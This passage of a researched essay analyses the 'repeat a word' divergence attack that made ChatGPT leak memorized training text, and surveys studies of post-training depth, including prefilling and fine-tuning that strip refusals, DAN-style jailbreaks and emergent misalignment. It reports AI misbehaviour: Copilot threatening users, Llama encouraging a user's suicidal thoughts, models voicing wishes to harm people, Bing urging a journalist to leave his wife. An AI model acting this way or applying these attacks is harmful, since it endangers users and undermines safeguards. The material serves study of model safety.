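Another difficulty is that copied text doesn't always come from the model's memory. ChatGPT can also fetch web pages while it answers and copy from them. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing this feature with training. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also separates the two. The foundation considers the training probably lawful, but not fetching pages and reproducing them in answers. Only copying from memory matters for research on memorization, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether text was memorized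 or fetched.

The publishers have also challenged the sample. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to penalize OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. OpenAI denies breaking an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its search tools. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the penalties could bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations. The rate of 0.00012% would be too low if the deleted conversations contained more copying than the surviving ones, but an accusation of deletion is not evidence that they did.

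As of 2 November 2026, Judge Stein had not ruled on whether the training was fair use. Each side had until 20 November to reply to the other's arguments, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer*. A decision is unlikely before 2027, according to CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*.

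## Did the assistant persona collapse? Four readings of the same event

A language model's parameters do not change while it writes, so after ChatGPT went from repeating "poem" to outputting a stranger's email signature, a user could open a new conversation and get the usual polite assistant. The persona disappeared only from the rest of that text, and there are four main explanations for this. The persona may be a thin covering over a base model. It may depend on a chat context that the repetition diluted. The repetition may have caused a processing fault that has little to do with character. Or the model may only ever simulate texts, and it may have switched to a different one.

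### A thin covering over a base model

This explanation comes from the researchers' wording. Nasr and colleagues wanted ChatGPT to "escape" its alignment training and "fall back to its original language modeling objective". In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the announcement that accompanied their paper, they describe the model as falling back "on its pre-training data". Iyer paraphrases this as falling back "on the base model".

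These phrases mean different things. An objective is the score that training tries to improve, and no training happens while ChatGPT answers a user. ChatGPT also has no separate base model to fall back on. Post-training altered the base model's parameters, and ChatGPT uses the altered ones for every token, including those after divergence. The researchers observed a change in behaviour, from chat replies to text that reads like web pages.

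A literal version of the claim would be that the two models become equivalent after the repetitions. If P₀ gives the base model's probabilities, P₁ gives ChatGPT's, and c is the text up to the point of divergence, then

P₁(y | c) ≈ P₀(y | c)

for every possible next token y, even though the two differ a great deal in an ordinary chat. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI never released the base model.

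Some of the evidence fits the view that the persona is a covering. In the same runs, ChatGPT stopped addressing a user and printed explicit text and personal details that an assistant would normally withhold. Post-training had taught it both to address a user and to withhold such material.

Understanding AI uses "thin" in a different sense, calling the first ChatGPT's character "rather thin" because OpenAI had specified so little of it. The system message began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the ideal behind it, a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant that Anthropic had proposed in 2021, left open whether the assistant should sound robotic or sarcastic. In January 2023, six months before Nasr noticed the repeated-word trick, OpenAI changed the message to name the character ChatGPT, and the character acquired fixed traits, such as denying that it was conscious.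 But how much detail a character has is separate from how easily a model drops it, since developers could train a model to keep very firmly to a vague character.

The researchers distinguished what the base model could do from what ChatGPT should be expected to do. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argues that if ChatGPT started writing hate speech, nobody would call this obvious in advance just because the base model could write it too, since post-training is meant to prevent such output. The announcement concludes that companies should test the base model, the post-trained model and the complete product.

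### A lost chat context

Post-training makes assistant-like replies likely in texts that have the chat format, with its system message and turn labels, but it may have much less effect on other texts. On this view, the persona is a response to certain cues, and it will disappear if those cues stop having an effect.

The theorem of Yona and colleagues describes how that could happen. The system message, the user's request and the label that opens the assistant's turn all come before the repetitions, so they belong to the fixed prompt whose influence fades. In terms of the next token y,

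P(y | chat labels, request, n copies of "poem") → P(y | "poem")

as n grows. The instruction to repeat the word fades, and so does every sign that the text is a chat. Yona and colleagues do not discuss the assistant persona, so this is an application of their result and not a finding of theirs.

ChatGPT usually keeps writing as the assistant in long conversations, even though they also push the system message far into the past. An ordinary conversation keeps renewing cues that several hundred copies of "poem" lack: each turn brings another label, and the assistant's earlier replies are examples of how the assistant writes.

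Long conversations can still affect the persona in other ways. As an example of how they can pull a model away from its intended character, Understanding AI describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who asked ChatGPT about pi one afternoon in May 2025 and began a conversation that lasted weeks. When he remarked that scientists took a "2D approach to a 4D world", the model praised him for an "incredibly insightful" way of putting it. The model was a bad conversational partner but remained one, so length alone evidently doesn't produce what happened when it was asked to repeat "poem".

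### A processing fault

Yona and colleagues treat divergence as a malfunction in which the network processes a run of identical tokens as if it were the beginning of a text. If they are right, divergence provides almost no evidence about the assistant's character.

A fault in the network should also show up with inputs other than those that first exposed it. Yona and colleagues confirmed this by triggering the same disruption with some inputs that do not repeat a token exactly.

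Their repair of LLaMA 7B helps distinguish this explanation from dilution of the context. The repair acts on the sink neurons and leaves the first attention layer alone, so the prompt is still as diluted there as before. Yet the repaired model kept writing "company". Dilution in the first layer was therefore not enough to make the model stop repeating the word, and the false sinks also had to form. But blocking the sinks probably also lets later layers pay more attention to the prompt, because the copies attract less of it. In that case, the sink fault is how the model loses its context, and the two explanations describe parts of the same process.

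The fault explains why the repetition stops, but not why ChatGPT then wrote about fantasy novels while LLaMA produced a loop of bland sentences. Explaining that difference requires an account of what a language model does with whatever context it has left.

### A simulator that began a different text

The fourth explanation predates the attack. In the September 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that people should distinguish a language model from the characters in the text it generates. Janus compared the model, which the essay calls a simulator, to the laws of physics, and the characters, which it calls simulacra, to the things those laws govern. A simulated character can have goals or opinions that the simulator doesn't share.

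In "Role play with large language models", published in *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds take a related view, describing a chatbot as playing a part that is never completely fixed. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person picks an object at the start. A chatbot claims to do the same, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and each further token rules some out.

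The assistant is an odd character to simulate, because at first there was hardly any text about it. This is the central point of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). One reader's comment on the essay describes its core insight as the assistant's "highly underspecified starting point", which models then filled in partly from what people write about language models.

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* argues that janus's early work is still relevant to modern chatbots, partly because most of what a chatbot knows about the world still comes from its original training. *LLMs roleplay characters* recommends both essays as background to a later version of the idea, Anthropic's "persona selection model".

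There is good evidence that base models work out what kind of text they are continuing. Understanding AI reports that it gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B a 143-word excerpt from an article by one of its writers, Timothy B. Lee. The model identified Lee as the author, even though the article was newer than the model, but did a poor job of continuing it in his style.

If ChatGPT is a simulator, it did nothing unusual when it moved from "book" to book blogs. It switched from continuing a chat to continuing a blog. The older "DAN" prompts fit the same description. From December 2022, users told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, a character free of the usual rules, and GPT-3.5 would do it. But DAN still answered the user. The "book" transcript has no user in it, so the model had left the conversation as well as the assistant character.

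The weakness of this explanation is that a competent simulator should not have left. Suppose there are two kinds of document. In one, a word repeats endlessly, and each copy has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another. In the other, which is a million times as common, the chance is 50%. Each further copy then multiplies the odds in favour of the endless kind by

0.999 / 0.5 ≈ 2

After 20 copies, the odds that the repetition is endless are about even, and after 40 they are a million to one in favour. These numbers are invented, but with any sensible ones, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to another copy as the run gets longer. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct behaved this way with words of two or three tokens but did the opposite with single-token words, so something must have interfered with its processing of the text it was supposed to continue.

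### Four facts to test them on

The table shows what each explanation would lead one to expect, if it had to stand on its own.

| Explanation | Base models diverge too | The subject follows the word | Words of several tokens cause no divergence | Diverged text is often nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin covering | not expected | no prediction | not expected | not expected |
| Lost chat context | expected | expected | only partly expected | no prediction |
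| Processing fault | expected | no prediction | expected | expected |
| Simulator | no prediction | expected | no prediction | not expected |

Base models also diverge, which is a problem for the reading that the persona is a covering, because a base model has no persona to lose. A supporter could reasonably reply that repetition breaks every model and that in ChatGPT the break removed the persona. But that supporter would concede that a weak persona did not cause the break.

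The link between the repeated word and the subject of the text that follows fits both the simulator reading and the lost-context reading, since "poem" is still in the context when the request to repeat it no longer affects the output. But this is the least certain of the four facts, because Nasr and colleagues did not count how often the link held.

Words of several tokens are the best test, because to a person, repeating one is the same request as repeating a one-token word, yet ChatGPT either carried it out or declined. Only the fault predicts a difference that depends on how the tokenizer splits a word. Fading context explains the refusals, since ChatGPT declined before it had repeated anything, when the chat labels were still at full strength. But the labels must have faded when ChatGPT repeated a word of several tokens at length, and it never drifted into other text.

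That last case is less informative about the persona than it looks, because an assistant following an order to write the same word thousands of times and a text predictor copying a pattern produce identical output. The persona might have disappeared long before without any visible change in the text.

The fourth fact should be that the diverged text was "often nonsensical", as Nasr and colleagues put it, rather than mostly nonsense, as people often say. They don't define the term or give a rate, and the "book" run they published is fairly coherent apart from slips like the two Fowlers. Still, frequent nonsense would be surprising if an intact base model had surfaced, or if a simulator had simply moved on to another document. It makes more sense if the false sinks disturbed the later layers as well. A proper test would compare the diverged text with ordinary samples from OpenAI's base model,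 which also writes nonsense at times.

The facts favour the fault as the cause of the break. What followed is best described as the model continuing from the little context that still had an effect, which no longer included the signs of a chat. The covering reading is right that post-training had left a lot of web text in the model, but it doesn't explain well why repetition brought that text out.

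### Where the explanations cannot be told apart

The covering and the lost context both predict web-like text after the break, so that text can't decide between them. An experiment could, if it measured how far the post-trained model differs from its own base model in a given context c. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (no relation to the divergence in the attack):

D(c) = Σ P₁(y | c) × log [P₁(y | c) / P₀(y | c)]

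where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. One would measure it in an ordinary chat, in the same text without the chat labels, and after a long run of one token.

If D is already close to zero without the labels, the persona depends on the chat format, and repetition is just an indirect way of removing that format. If D stays high without the labels but drops to zero after the repetitions, the repetitions have removed more than the format, and "covering" is a fair description. If D stays high throughout, the base model never showed through, and the web-like text came from a model that post-training had changed in ways a reader can't see. Only OpenAI could have run this test on gpt-3.5-turbo, but outsiders can run it on Llama 2 because Meta released both the base and chat versions.

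No such measurement would distinguish the lost-context reading from the simulator reading. On both readings, the assistant appears only when the context calls for it. They differ over whether the model has a stable character of its own beneath the ones it plays, and a single episode can hardly settle that. The simulator reading would be less plausible if habits from post-training had appeared where they didn't belong, for example if the fantasy bloggers had kept breaking off to offer further assistance. The bloggers didn't do this, but that is evidence from only one transcript.

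The simulator view can explain output that reads like an assistant, a blogger or gibberish, so any one of these is only weak evidence for it. The view is more useful as a warning against treating whatever appears in the output, whether blogger or assistant, as the model's real self.

### Why boredom is a poor explanation

Users who watch a chatbot write "poem" hundreds of times and then change the subject tend to say it got bored. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work helps explain why that explanation is tempting and why it fails. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

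People who take the physical stance predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. Those who take the design stance assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring. Those who take the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's classic example is a chess computer, whose opponent can't follow its calculations but can do well by assuming that it wants to win and will find the good moves.

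Dennett judges a stance by the predictions it makes possible. The intentional stance predicts ChatGPT's behavior well most of the time. It works even in the repeated-word experiments when the word is several tokens long. A helpful assistant given a pointless order might well carry it out or decline, and ChatGPT did one or the other.

The stance doesn't explain why it matters that a word is a single token. Boredom should depend on how monotonous a task is, and repeating a two-token word is as monotonous as repeating a one-token word. A bored assistant would presumably stop or remark on the task, and would have no reason to recite a website's terms of service. Boredom also doesn't explain why "company" yielded so much more training text than "know". We would only know to call "company" the more tedious word after seeing the result.

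The token-level account can be tested. Llama 2 splits "bites" into two tokens, so it should be able to go on repeating the word, while a model that treats "bites" as one token should eventually break off after a long run of it. If boredom were the cause, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

Dennett pointed out that the design stance works only as long as a thing functions properly. When an alarm clock fails to ring, someone has to look inside. Yona and colleagues did roughly that with the open models they studied, at a level well above the electric currents in a chip. They describe their work as an account of the algorithm and its implementation, terms they take from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The sink neurons arose in training without an engineer designing them, but they have a function, so it makes sense to say they can malfunction.

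After the break, the intentional stance becomes useful again, but its target is now a character in the text. Someone who reads the first half of a "book" review can predict the second half fairly well by asking what an enthusiastic blogger would want to say. The blogger's wants don't help predict when the model will stop writing "book".

### The claim that repetition made a model complain of suffering

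A more dramatic version of the boredom story spread in 2024. Its best-known source is a May episode of Joe Rogan's podcast with Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, which had written a report on AI risk for the US State Department. They said that GPT-4, when asked to repeat the word "company" over and over, would eventually snap and start talking about itself and how it was suffering from the repetition. They called this "rant mode" and said that reducing it had become a routine engineering target at leading AI companies.

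The Harrises did not show a transcript, give the full prompt or say how often it happened, so their account remains second-hand testimony. It may well be based on something employees at these companies saw, since they can observe models and test results that never become public, but outsiders can't check the account in this form.

Their example uses the word "company", which is also at the top of the chart that Nasr and colleagues had published six months earlier. This suggests that the story drew on the divergence attack or on talk about it, though it could be a coincidence. But the researchers' list of the kinds of text that followed the repetitions includes no complaints from the model about its task.

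That absence is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers were looking for text that matched existing web pages, so they would have missed an original complaint about having to write "company". They also worked mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo, whereas the Harrises were talking about GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood showed in January 2024 that GPT-4 could diverge too, but in their longest reported run it kept repeating its phrase without an outburst.

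A chatbot could plausibly produce such a speech now and then. Stories about machines that resent their work are common, and so are online discussions of whether chatbots suffer. A model that has just written one word several hundred times, in a text that still identifies it as an AI, could easily continue with such a scene. Shanahan and colleagues similarly interpret chatbots' statements that they want to survive as role play based on human writing.

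Chatbots have also produced alarming speeches without repeated-word prompts. In February 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and disliked being legally required to worship it. According to Understanding AI, Copilot played the role, insisted on the name and threatened users who objected with "pain, torture, and death". Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and blocked it within days. The user had supplied the whole character in two sentences, so the threats were poor evidence of Copilot's own goals.

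A complaint during repetition would also be hard to reconcile with the other evidence on divergence. The "book" run contains no trace of an AI or its task. A complaint about writing "company" would still refer to the task and address the user in the voice of an AI. That would be a change in the assistant's behaviour, whereas the leaked web pages suggest that the chat context was lost.

Anyone with access to a model that complains while repeating a word could test whether the monotony of the task causes the complaints by using words of different token lengths. If it does, the complaints should be just as common with words of two or three tokens. If they appear only with single-token words, they depend on the same processing quirk that produced the book blogs and the shop conditions, and would be hard to take as a report on how the task felt.

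## Other evidence on how deep post-training goes

People who call the assistant persona "thin" can mean at least four things:

- Post-training changes the model very little.
- It changes the model's behaviour in only some situations, such as conversations in the chat format.
- It leaves most of what the base model learned in place.
- Someone can easily undo it.

Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a developer could change how a model replies to everything, and a little further training might still reverse that change.

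The repeated-word result is mainly evidence about what post-training leaves in place. ChatGPT recited text from its original training, so post-training can't have removed that text. The result is also some evidence about the range of situations in which the persona appears, because it was missing from what ChatGPT wrote after a long run of one token. The result doesn't show how much post-training changed the model, since outsiders had no base model to compare it with. The attack also didn't undo the post-training, because the next conversation began with the usual assistant. Researchers have since tested all four claims more directly, mostly on open models.

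### How much post-training changes

The claim that post-training changes little is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for post-training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's replies to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The LIMA model could also hold a conversation, although its 1,000 examples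 included no dialogues.

Refusing harmful requests was harder to teach this way. Only 13 of the examples involved a refusal, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Ten prompts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model can learn an assistant's manner from far less training than it needs to refuse reliably.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining tokens related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while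 the words that carried facts mostly matched.

This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues a reply that the chat model has begun. It can easily continue "Thank you for asking! The", but it might never have written those words itself. A few tokens can also determine the rest of a reply. The remaining 7.8% is about 23 tokens in a 300-token reply, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal.

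Lin and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, D(c), which could help explain why ChatGPT lost its persona. The divergence shrank as the replies went on, but these were ordinary replies, so the result doesn't show what D would be after 300 copies of "poem".

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* provides evidence on the other side. If post-training taught only a format, more examples should soon stop helping. Instead, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, approximately as

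P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 10, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.07. The pattern was more regular for maths, coding and multi-step questions than for following instructions, so the hypothesis may describe an assistant's manner better than its abilities.

The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three separate arguments: that developers can adapt a base model with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a good prompt alone. None of these implies the others, and the original statement doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that the early studies showed only that superficial methods work to some degree.

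The early results may also be out of date. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and they expect more of it to make models less similar to their base models. They cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training can teach a model something new. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

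### Which situations post-training covers

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly affects the first few tokens of its replies. In the paper's test of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting a reply with a refusal makes harmful answers much less common, even without post-training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Refusals in ordinary text rarely end in compliance, so a text predictor will usually continue refusing.

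The researchers then compared the chat and base models' predictions along the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train refusals. People who write example responses don't normally start giving harmful instructions and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning to learn from.

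Qi and colleagues' finding may help explain why ChatGPT stopped sounding like an assistant after it diverged, since the divergence came hundreds of tokens into a reply, where post-training may have had little effect. However, they studied refusals, and the persona also includes habits such as addressing the user, which could extend much further into a reply. The finding doesn't explain why ChatGPT stopped repeating the word, since base models also stop.

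Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from particular training methods. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the reply by training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents the training examples in stages. The method averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100 of a reply on a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

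A model may also detect harmful text without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activity differs more and more clearly between harmful and harmless replies as the replies get longer. The difference hardly shows at a reply's ordinary tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert the label that opens an assistant's turn. This suggests that the chat labels do more than mark who is speaking, which fits the view that ChatGPT lost its persona when the labels stopped influencing it.

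Experiments without the chat format have had mixed results. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" with no labels around it. The model continued the text as if it were part of a code file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

The assistant persona can disappear even in an ordinary chat. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use in templates, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a Python script. The message contained no repetition, so a long run of one token is only one way to make a chat model write something other than a reply.

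But some effects of post-training reach beyond the assistant's replies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it strongly favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model was typically close to even.

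Claude was predicting the user's words here, so its preferences had affected text outside the assistant's turn. It also always changed the subject when continuing a document that listed steps for making anthrax, even though the document had no chat labels.

A company ran these tests on its own models, and Marks and colleagues describe some of the results only as what they have seen "in our experience". Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training affects only the assistant's replies. ChatGPT in 2023 was evidently less consistent, since it printed explicit material after diverging. Its training may have been weaker, or the subjects less extreme, but the two cases are too different to tell.

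### What stays and what post-training adds

There is strong evidence that post-training leaves material from pretraining in place. ChatGPT had kept passages that it almost never completed on request, and studies of its internals would probably have found much else that it shared with its base model. Researchers have looked for such overlap in open models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into "features" that each ideally correspond to one concept. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too, which suggests that both use largely the same concepts.

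They also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concerned refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the chat labels.

That percentage doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, because a single feature involved in refusals could affect thousands of replies. The method may also miss features that post-training created. Marks and colleagues warn that these may be harder to interpret than features inherited from the base model, in which case researchers would mostly find the inherited ones.

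Models also memorize post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* recovered examples used in both training on sample responses and reinforcement learning. Training a base model on the recovered data gave it a meaningful part of the original assistant's performance. Post-training had therefore added detailed content to the model as well as changing its style.

This study used a looser standard than the 50-token rule for ChatGPT. It compared texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a paraphrase could count as a match. That makes sense for maths problems and instructions, because a reworded example may be just as useful for training. But it means the amount recovered can't be compared with the amount of web text that ChatGPT leaked.

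### How easily further training undoes it

Post-training can be easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and tested it after every few updates to its parameters:

| Updates | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Limiting how far training could shift the model's predictions for those tokens made the refusals more durable, so some of the fragility is avoidable.

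The experiment removed the model's refusals, but not the whole persona. A model that answers a harmful question is still answering a user.

Nasr and colleagues removed the conversational behaviour from chat models with a small amount of further training on completing text. The models then continued whatever text they received, and they also began to emit memorized web text. The copied share of gpt-3.5-turbo's output rose from 0.08% to between 4.27% and 16.87%, depending on the training text. The model is unlikely to have learned all these passages from so little training, especially as the researchers excluded matches with the new training text from the count.

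The range shows that the result depends on which training text is used, so the higher figure is not an estimate of how often OpenAI's base model would have copied its training data.

The same training had less effect on the largest Llama 2 chat model. Its copying rate rose from zero to at most 1.44%, well below the 4.11% of its base model. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the chat model had memorized more text that was harder to extract. Meta's post-training may instead have erased some of what the base model had memorized. Reversing the chat behaviour evidently does not restore the base model.

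### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Training a model to change one habit can also change its behavior elsewhere. In a 2025 study recounted by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It counts against one version of the idea that post-training is a thin covering, in which the covering consists of many separate habits, such as declining one kind of request and apologizing for another, and changing one leaves the others alone.

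*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up studies that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Even a very simple change to the network can be enough. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, a large table of parameters, and the smallest version of the change replaces it with

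W′ = W + baᵀ

where a and b are two lists of numbers and baᵀ is the table of all their products. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but training has to find only 10,000.

In these results, the persona seems deep in that its parts are connected, since changing how a model writes code also affects what it says about power. It is also shallow, because a small, narrow change can shift it.

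The altered models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, however, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad "yet uneven" across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers by using the models' internal activity before the narrow training, including the base model's. The outcome therefore seems to depend on existing tendencies as well as the new examples.

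### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the persona inside three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
2. They had each model answer 240 questions under every instruction, and also answer them as its normal self.
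3. They discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role well enough.
4. They averaged the model's hidden states over the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers for each role and one for the normal assistant.
5. They subtracted the average of the roles from the assistant's list.

The result is a direction v in the space of hidden states, called the Assistant Axis. For any hidden state h, the product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the model is toward the assistant end of this axis. Roles like consultant and reviewer are near that end, while roles like ghost and bard are near the other.

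To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' hidden states along it. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often made the models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

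#### When models drift

The researchers then measured the models' position during conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another AI model played the user. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other AI models played the user.

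Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice pulled the model strongly away from the assistant persona, while practical questions and clearly defined tasks kept it in that persona.

The latest message predicted a model's position fairly well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it predicted the change since the previous reply poorly. A model can therefore return to the assistant persona when a later message prompts it to. In one example, a user got Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it consistently answered harmful requests. After the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, Qwen moved back into the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

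Drift can be harmful. In one simulated conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers could reduce such behaviour by adjusting the hidden state whenever it fell below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the state is below the threshold τ, the formula moves it back up to τ. Otherwise the last term is zero and the state doesn't change. Applying this to several layers cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of ability.

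Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. That fits the therapy and philosophy conversations, but the coding and writing results show that models keep to the persona in much everyday use. The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study: none of the models was among the most advanced, none used step-by-step reasoning, and a single direction probably can't capture everything about a persona. Simulated users may also behave differently from people, although people have seen similar drift. Understanding AI recounts that during a two-hour conversation in early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

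#### What the axis could reveal about repetition

A model that claims to be Alex Carter or encourages a user's delusions is still talking to someone, unlike ChatGPT after it diverged.

The axis could still help show when the persona disappeared, which ChatGPT's output leaves unclear. Researchers could have Llama 3.3 70B repeat a single-token word and track the model's position on the axis as it does so. If the position fell long before the model stopped repeating the word, the persona would have been gone while the model still seemed to be following the instruction. They would need to compare this with a word of several tokens, since any long repetition may look unlike ordinary assistant text.

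### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine many of these findings in their persona selection model. It builds on the simulator view and adds that post-training selects and refines one of the simulated characters, the assistant. The Assistant Axis fits this model well, because Lu and colleagues also found it in base models. When they pushed two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as people in helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training apparently built on characters that the base models could already simulate.

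The two studies are not fully independent, since Jack Lindsey worked on both and several of the other researchers also work at Anthropic.

The idea also explains emergent misalignment. In its strictest form, training on an example works like evidence about who the assistant is. If x is a request and y the response that training rewards, then

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

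To use invented numbers, suppose the character writing a program initially has a 1% chance of being malicious and is otherwise honest, and that a malicious character inserts a security hole 50% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. One insecure program then raises the probability that the character is malicious to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects.

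If the user asks for insecure code, however, an honest programmer would write it too, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. As this predicts, experiments found that models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned when the training requests explicitly ask for it.

Marks and colleagues think this strict form is too strong. It describes a post-trained model as the base model with a different estimate of who is speaking, but that doesn't explain features that appear only after post-training or Claude's influence on the user's coin flip. They are also unsure whether the assistant's character explains all of a chatbot's behaviour, or whether the underlying model could develop goals of its own.

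Marks and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model is trying to simulate the assistant and doing it badly. That may be right, but the idea is hard to refute, because any odd behaviour can be explained as poor simulation and the idea therefore makes few firm predictions.

Marks and colleagues discuss the repeated-word attack as a case in which the model stops simulating the assistant. In their view, the persona is "breaking down" and the model goes back to producing plausible text in other voices. This describes the "book" transcript well but, like the simulator view, doesn't explain why only single-token words cause the breakdown. A processing fault could explain this, and Marks and colleagues already allow for such faults. They attribute the effect of gibberish strings that make models comply with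 harmful requests to "bugs" in the model, which distort the assistant without being part of its character.
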